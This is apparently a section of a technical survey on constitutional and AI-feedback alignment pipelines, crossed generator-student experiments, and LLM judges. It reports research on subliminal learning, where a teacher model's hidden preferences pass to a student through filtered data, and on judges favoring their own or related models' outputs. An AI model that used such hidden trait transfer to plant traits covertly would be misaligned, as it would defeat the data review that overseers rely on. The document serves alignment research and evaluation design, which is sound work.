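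Because the weights are explicit, a developer can change one, which isn't possible with an ordinary reward model. Gaebler and colleagues added a penalty for sycophancy, and all three students then rated the same text more similarly whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. The penalty also worked on arguments, although training had used only poems and mathematical solutions.

### Copying the labeler's answers instead

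A model that judges responses well enough to label preferences can often write good responses too, so why use it only for labels? Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared the two uses in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, with base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

In the labeling version, the student first learned from GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts. GPT-4 or Claude then compared answers to the remaining prompts, and the student learned from these comparisons through DPO. This usually worked well. AlpacaEval win rates could be more than 10 percentage points higher than with fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone, although Llama 7B gained much less with GPT-4's labels.

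Then Sharma and colleagues dropped the labels and fine-tuned each base model directly on answers written by GPT-4 or Claude. For every base model, this matched or beat the version with labels. When GPT-4 wrote the initial answers as well as the labels, the labels added little or nothing. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had come from starting with a weaker model's answers and then using a stronger model to judge.

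Sharma and colleagues concluded that preference labels bring a significant gain over plain fine-tuning only when the base model is strong enough and the labeler is more capable than the model that wrote the fine-tuning answers. They explain the second condition by arguing that a labeler can only choose among answers from the model being trained, so it can't show that model anything better than its own best answer, even if that answer is mediocre.

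They also swapped the preference data between two students. Llama 7B won 45.0% of its AlpacaEval comparisons after training on pairs that included its own answers, and 47.6% after training on pairs with Mistral 7B's. Mistral won 71.1% with its own answers and 68.5% with Llama's. Scores differed by more than 20 points between students, but by less than 3 when only the source of the answers changed. This makes it less likely that Llama 7B gained little because its own answers were too poor to learn from.

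These experiments tested general answer quality. The labeler had no list of principles, and AlpacaEval barely tests refusals. The result could differ for harmlessness, where even a weak student can produce a decent refusal for the labeler to reward. Still, it suggests a comparison for Zhang's Llama 3 8B project, which used GPT-4o to label about 6,000 pairs. GPT-4o could instead have written 6,000 answers under the same principles. If fine-tuning on those answers worked as well, the labeling stage would be hard to justify, except as a way to keep GPT-4o's wording out of the student.

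### A Swiss charter with a Qwen judge

The largest open project to give a labeler a written charter is probably Apertus, a Swiss model with 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. *Apertus* (2025), its technical report, describes a charter of 11 articles that runs a little over two pages. Some articles cover the usual topics of accuracy and harm, while others draw on Swiss political traditions such as consensus-building and collective decision-making. The developers surveyed 163 Swiss residents and found that, excluding neutral replies, an average of 97% agreed that chatbots should follow each article.

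The charter governed only part of the training. Qwen3-32B first sorted the prompts into controversial and ordinary ones. About 380,000 ordinary prompts went to Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. The charter was applied to the roughly 73,000 controversial prompts, where the answer depends on a person's values.

Qwen3-32B read the full charter, a question and an answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 9 without giving an explanation. The pipeline averaged the nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen gave each one. For example, 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 would produce a score of 7.4. Qwen then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs. Pairwise comparison had proved slightly more accurate than single ratings, but it costs more to run.

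Training used only the ranking of these scores. Apertus had written ten answers to each prompt, and the reward for any answer was the share of those ten that scored no higher than it did. A judge that rates every answer a point too high therefore does no harm, but one that favors one side of a political question does, because this changes the ranking.

The check on the judge would not have caught a bias like that. The developers had Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse step by step, then tested whether its scores fell accordingly. This shows that the judge can detect falling quality, at least in answers Qwen itself has degraded. It provides little evidence about whether Qwen interprets the article on human agency as a Swiss voter would. The survey doesn't provide that evidence either, because respondents approved the text, not Qwen's application of it. Qwen3-32B was also one of the five outside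 models that wrote candidate answers, so it sometimes graded its own work. Running a second judge from another model family on a few thousand of the same answers would have given some idea of how much of the "Swiss" alignment came from Qwen.

### Open models as judges in 2026

Open judges have become much better since LLaMA-7B. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models that work much like SALMON's labeler, returning a probability for each possible verdict. On 4,850 judgments from three public tests of answer quality and factual accuracy, the model JEV was right 88.3% of the time. Six open models were within sampling error of that, and the best reached 89.0%. If accuracy were as high on a team's own pairs, the team would need less than twice as much data to make up for random labeling errors.

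Size still matters among open models. *OSReward* (2026) compared 27 judges on whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. The leading open judges scored close behind the best closed ones, but smaller open models lowered the open average. A 9-billion-parameter model that the project trained specifically for judging matched the closed models' average, so a small labeler may still work if it is trained for the task.

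The same comparison suggests that having several judges vote may not fix many errors, since voting helps when judges make different mistakes. In *OSReward*, judges from different model families agreed with each other almost as much as judges from the same family (0.71 against 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the best judges struggled with the same hard cases.

Most of this evidence concerns questions with a fairly clear answer. Open judges disagree far more on political questions, which are closer to what Apertus used its charter for. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout rated the stance of about 23,000 answers. Each pair of judges agreed on the category (against, neutral or in favor) for 61% to 72% of answers. They only had to describe the answers, whereas labeling preferences also requires deciding which answer better fits a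 principle, a further step on which judges can differ.

Some of a judge's errors come from how it weighs the attributes of an answer, not from misreading the answer. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had 21 judges rate answers on specific attributes, then changed only the weight of each attribute, fitting the weights to reference labels. Average accuracy over 17 datasets rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and every judge improved. One dataset with obvious differences in style accounted for part of the gain, but the average over the other 16 still rose by four points. A modest set of human labels may therefore be enough to correct a labeler that identifies the right attributes but weighs them badly.

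Candidate labelers should be tested on pairs of answers that the student model wrote, because public tests contain easier contrasts. People can label a sample of these pairs under the project's own principles, and each candidate can then judge the same pairs in both orders. With 200 pairs, the measured accuracy has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so a score of 54% can't be distinguished from chance. With 1,000 pairs, the margin is about three points. It also helps to measure accuracy separately for pairs in which one answer is much longer, praises itself, agrees with the user, or puts a warning before dangerous information. A labeler that scores 85% overall but 30% on one of these groups will teach the student that fault, and using more of its labels will reinforce it.

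## Measuring how much the generating model mattered

Swapping another model while holding the student fixed, as Yang and colleagues did when they compared labelers, shows how much the swap mattered only for that student. In the full experiment, every generator writes a dataset and every student trains on every dataset.

### Runs and controls

With two generators and two students, the grid has four training runs. All four use the same principles, prompts, sampling settings, labeler (if the recipe has one) and number of training examples. A filter may keep fewer of the second generator's answers than of the first's, which would make the second dataset smaller. The experimenters can keep the datasets the same size by using only the prompts for which both generators' answers passed. This also hides a real weakness of the second generator, so they should report both pass rates.

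Each student also needs reference scores. One is its score before training, which for Llama 2 70B on the HHH Eval was already high.

Another baseline is the untrained student's score with the principles in its prompt. If prompting works as well as training, the pipeline has only saved the tokens the principles take up in each prompt. The comparison also shows how much of the prompted behavior a trained student keeps without the principles in its prompt, as it did for Dhoot and colleagues' models.

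Another baseline is to rerun the whole pipeline without the principles. The generator still answers, critiques and revises, but it is told only to improve the answer. Any gain the student makes in this run comes from the generator's own tendencies and from fine-tuning itself. Only the additional gain from restoring the principles can be attributed to them.

Deleting a rule may have no effect even when the generator follows its rules. A generator that already refuses to help with theft will refuse with or without a rule about crime, so the experimenters might wrongly conclude that it ignores its rules. Reversing the rule can distinguish the two cases, because a generator that follows its rules should then shift the student's behavior in the opposite direction. Style rules are safe to reverse, as SALMON did with its principle on concise answers, but reversing a rule against helping criminals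 would produce a dataset of criminal advice.

### An invented two-by-two example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Student A shares a base model with generator X, and student B shares one with generator Y. The scores are percentages on a test of how well each student follows the principles.

| Student | Data from X | Data from Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| B | 66 | 72 | 69 |
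| Average | 73 | 71 | |

Three comparisons summarize the grid:

$$\text{generator effect} = \frac{80+66}{2} - \frac{70+72}{2} = 73 - 71 = 2$$

$$\text{student effect} = \frac{80+70}{2} - \frac{66+72}{2} = 75 - 69 = 6$$

$$\text{matched-pair advantage} = \frac{80+72}{2} - \frac{70+66}{2} = 76 - 68 = 8$$

Switching from Y's data to X's raises student A's score by 10 points and lowers student B's by 6. The generator effect is only 2 points because it averages these opposite changes. A team that tested only A would report that X is a much better generator than Y, and a team that tested only B would report the reverse.

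A team that moved the whole recipe from one base model to the other would have only two scores, 80 and 72. The difference of 8 is the student effect plus the generator effect. Both scores come from matched pairs, so the advantage of matching cancels out. It is a coincidence that this advantage is also 8.

Suppose A scored 50 before training and B scored 44. Both students then gained 25 points on average, so the whole student effect existed before training. The other two effects stay at 2 and 8 because they depend only on how each student's score changes between the two datasets.

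Repeating the experiment without the principles gives a second grid of scores. Suppose student A scores 68 when trained on X's data and 66 when trained on Y's, with neither generator given the principles. If the scores with the principles were 80 and 70, the principles added 12 points through X but only 4 through Y. Anyone reusing a constitution with a new generator needs this comparison most, but the Dromedary team, Hugging Face and Zhang did not run it.

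The formula can also give a matched-pair advantage when matching has no effect. Suppose Y's data is twice as good as X's, and student B learns twice as much from any data as student A. The gains might be 10 and 20 points for A, and 20 and 40 for B. The formula gives (10 + 40)/2 − (20 + 20)/2, or 5 points. The first example is more convincing because A does better with X's data and B does better with Y's, a reversal that better data and a better learner can't produce on their own.

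### Code models trained on each other's data

*SelfCodeAlign* (Wei, Cassano and colleagues, 2024), a study of programming, comes closest to a real grid. It had base models write their own fine-tuning data. The model reads a function from a public code collection, lists the programming concepts in it, and creates a new task based on them. It then writes several solutions, each with tests. The pipeline runs the tests and keeps one passing solution per task.

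Wei and colleagues ran this with five base models, starting from the same 37,000 functions, and trained students on the results. The table shows the percentage of problems each student solved on HumanEval+, a Python programming test.

| Training data from | CodeQwen1.5 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | StarCoder2 15B | Llama 3 8B | StarCoder2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.7 | 44.5 | 37.8 | 29.3 | 27.4 |
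| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 65.2 | 62.2 | 57.3 | 43.3 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 59.1 | 65.9 | 53.0 | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 56.1 | – | 55.5 | 40.2 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9 | – | – | 42.7 | 34.1 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 48.8 | – | – | – | 35.4 |

DeepSeek-Coder and CodeQwen start from almost the same score, and each was trained on both models' data. Each student did better on its own data, by 3.7 and 6.1 points, so the average matched-pair advantage is 4.9. The generator effect is only 1.2 points, in favor of CodeQwen's data, and the student effect is 1.9, in favor of DeepSeek-Coder. These results are suggestive at most, because HumanEval+ has 164 problems and the 3.7- and 6.1-point gaps amount to only six and ten of them.

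CodeQwen also forms a complete square with each of the three weaker models. The formula gives matched-pair advantages of roughly 4 to 6 points in these squares too, but in all three, both students did better on CodeQwen's data. The same pattern would appear if CodeQwen were just a better generator and a faster learner, so only the DeepSeek-Coder square is good evidence that matching helps.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a base model can learn more from data it generated itself than from a slightly stronger model's data, but that it learns most from a clearly stronger model's. StarCoder2 3B scored 35.4 when trained on its own data, 34.1 on Llama 3's and 42.1 on DeepSeek-Coder's.

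In a larger run, GPT-4o also answered the tasks that CodeQwen had written. CodeQwen scored 65.9 after training on GPT-4o's answers and 67.1 after training on its own, a difference of two problems. However, only CodeQwen's answers had been screened with tests. Screening alone made a bigger difference in another comparison, where CodeQwen scored 61.6 after training on randomly chosen answers and 65.2 after training on passing ones. No test program can check whether a revised answer is harmless, so a generator that does well with code might do worse at revising answers to follow a constitution.

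Sharma and colleagues swapped preference data between Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, which gives another complete two-by-two comparison. The average score was the same whether the models trained on data containing their own answers or each other's. But matching had little chance to matter, because GPT-3.5 wrote one answer in every pair in both datasets, and both students had already trained on GPT-3.5's answers.

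### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model might also pick up something from a related generator that no reader could find in the data. Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental design in which a system prompt gives a teacher model a preference, such as a love of owls. The teacher then continues short lists of numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything else. A student trains on the remaining lists without seeing the system prompt, and afterwards it often names the owl as its favorite animal.

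The setup resembles Dromedary's, where text in the generator's prompt shaped the answers and the student trained on the answers alone. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely required teacher and student to share a base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes their explanation, which is that two models with the same starting weights respond to training in related ways. Learning from the teacher's outputs therefore moves the student in roughly the direction the teacher moved.

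Later experiments found that some transfer can occur between models with different bases, but confirmed that a shared base helps a great deal. Feng and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B write a million number lists under a prompt about loving cats, then trained two students on them. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama 3.1 8B student named it in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training.

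Tang and colleagues used small Pythia models, which let them vary the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data separately. They counted the students whose probability of naming the teacher's animal rose above that of every control student. The table shows these counts and the typical rise among the students counted.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
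|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

They found some transfer even between different architectures, and that passing on a preference and acquiring one are separate abilities. Among checkpoints saved during the pretraining of one model, some were good teachers but poor students. Multiplying a teacher factor by a student factor, with a correction for how close together the checkpoints were, explained 95% to 98% of the variation between pairs. This multiplicative pattern can look like a matched-pair advantage, so a real grid needs to be checked for it.

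Other tests across model families found no transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports none between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction for three animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used data closer to an alignment dataset, because its teacher answered 11,000 ordinary instructions. The teacher had learned to count letters in text, which the instructions did not involve. A student built on the same model as the teacher improved at counting by 16.8 percentage points, while a student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

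Training settings can hide or create the effect. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they updated all of a student's weights, and concluded that it comes from the small matrices LoRA adds. Feng and colleagues dispute this. With 25,800 lists, their student named the cat 3% of the time when they updated all its weights and 87% of the time when they used the smallest LoRA matrices. But updating all the weights also passed on the preference when they supplied far more lists. Both groups agree that LoRA, which both Dromedaries used, can make the transfer much stronger, so every cell of a grid should use the same training method.

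The system prompt used in testing matters as well. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. Up to 98% of its answers about favorite animals mentioned wolves under that prompt, and about 1% did when the prompt called it Qwen. Someone who tests a student under a system prompt other than the training one could miss a trait.

Number lists are an extreme case, because revisions in ordinary language carry visible traces that any student model can learn. Feng and colleagues examined a public dataset of answers to everyday instructions. A teacher model that favored Catholicism wrote the answers, which were then filtered to remove references to Catholicism. About one row in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When the researchers regenerated the data and filtered it with a different model, student models named Catholicism about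 half as often.

A student related to its generator may therefore acquire the visible style of the revisions and some hidden traits, while an unrelated student may acquire mostly the style. This is still a guess for principle-driven alignment, because subliminal learning used prompts about favorite animals, SelfCodeAlign used programming tasks, and neither tested written principles.

### Judges that favor their relatives

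A model usually grades the students, and its origins can bias the results. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. All three tended to prefer their own summaries. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better at recognizing their own text strengthened the preference.

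Some of this apparent favoritism is bad judging. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognize the right answer, and will then often choose its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. On AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B's average preference for its own inferior answers was 39.1%, only 6.8 points higher than for the substitutes. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 43.5% and 22.9 points. About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance under this control, so the bias is real in some judges but much smaller than it first appeared.

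In a crossed experiment, the greater danger is that a judge will favor students trained on answers from a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested for this. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained the base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B separately on each set of answers, then had the same three generators judge the students against each other.

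The leakage score measures how far the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average from two judges, as a percentage of that average. If the related judge gives the student 60% and the other gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, but about zero with GPT-4o and Llama. Replacing each judge with another model from the same series cut the score from 23.6% to 8.9%, and using older series from the same companies cut it to 2.8%.

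Style explains part of this. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task correctly identified which generator had taught each student 82.4% of the time. In a later version of the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison, rewriting the answers in a neutral style lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. When the generators supplied preference labels but no text, the score was 5.2%.

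In the invented grid, a judge that added 3 points to the score of every student trained on X's data would raise the generator effect from 2 to 5 but leave the student effect and the matched-pair advantage unchanged. Of the three, the generator effect therefore most needs a judge unrelated to either generator, plus a sample of human grades. *Open Character Training* used GLM 4.5 Air as both teacher and judge, so it lacked an unrelated judge.

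### What ten prompts can establish

Hugging Face's constitutional model avoided harm on 10 of 10 requests, and its baseline on 5 of the same 10. The five requests that both models handled safely are no evidence about which is safer. If the models were equally safe, each of the other five would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. The probability that all five go the same way, in either direction, is

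$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

This exact paired test just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. If six requests had differed, all in the same direction, the p-value would have been 0.031. Hugging Face's runs with a safety instruction did produce that result, 10 against 4, but that was one of four comparisons on the same ten requests, and with several comparisons the chance that at least one passes the threshold by luck is higher than 5%. The constitutional model was probably safer than the baseline, but ten prompts are too few to measure a smaller gap.

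The number needed depends on the gap $g$ between the two models' safe-answer rates and on the share $d$ of prompts where exactly one of them answers safely. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 0.05 level, it is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-g^2}\right)^2}{g^2}$$

The table assumes that the worse model is the only safe one on 5% of prompts.

| Gap | Only the better model safe | Only the worse model safe | Prompts needed |
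|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 35% | 5% | 33 |
| 20 points | 25% | 5% | 57 |
| 10 points | 15% | 5% | 155 |
| 5 points | 10% | 5% | 469 |

The exact test requires slightly more prompts. Comparing models that disagree more often also takes more prompts. For example, with shares of 20% and 10%, detecting a 10-point gap takes 233.

Each score in a grid comes from one generated dataset and one training run. Repeating either could change the score, and using more prompts doesn't remove this variation. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed for generating the data mattered much more than the seed for training, so each generator should produce several datasets. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, each effect in the invented grid has a standard error of 3 points with one run per cell and about 1.7 with three. Either number of runs would be enough to distinguish the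 matched-pair advantage of 8 points from noise, but not the generator effect of 2 points.

### The projects side by side

The last column of the table shows whether anyone changed the base model in one role while keeping everything else fixed. The last two rows are experiments without written principles.

| Project | Generator | Labeler | Student | Outside supervision | Base model varied alone? |
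|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Helpful model trained with RLHF | Normally a base model | Normally a base model | Human ratings of helpfulness | No, only model size |
| Dromedary | LLaMA-65B | None | LLaMA-65B | 910 pairs adapted from Vicuna | No |
| Sun and colleagues, Dromedary-2 | Llama 2 70B | Its own fine-tuned version | Llama 2 70B | At least 160,000 human preferences, in the reward model | No |
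| *RLCD* | LLaMA-7B or 30B | None, or the generator | LLaMA-7B | None in the training labels | No, answers and labels changed together |
| Hugging Face | Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 conversations, GPT-4 ratings | No |
| NVIDIA NeMo | Mistral-7B-Instruct, then the student | Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral 7B | Human comparisons of helpfulness | No |
| Zhang's Llama 3 project | Llama 3 8B after SFT | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 answers, GPT-4o labels, later GPT-4o-mini cleaning | No |
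| Chacón Menke and Phan | Four chat models | None | None trained | The chat models' earlier training | No, their later training differed too |
| *Open Character Training* | GLM 4.5 Air and each student | None | Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models | GLM 4.5 Air's answers | No, each student wrote part of its data |
| Dhoot and colleagues | Each student | A frozen copy of the student | Two Qwen and two Gemma models | Whatever shaped the starting models | No, teacher and student changed together |
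| Apertus | Apertus and five outside models | Qwen3-32B and a reward model | Apertus 8B and 70B | Both judges and the outside answers | No |
| Wei and colleagues, no principles | Five base models | Tests written by the generator | The same five models | None | Yes, in part of the grid |
| Sharma and colleagues, no principles | Llama 7B or Mistral 7B, plus GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 7B and Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 answers, GPT-4 labels | Yes |
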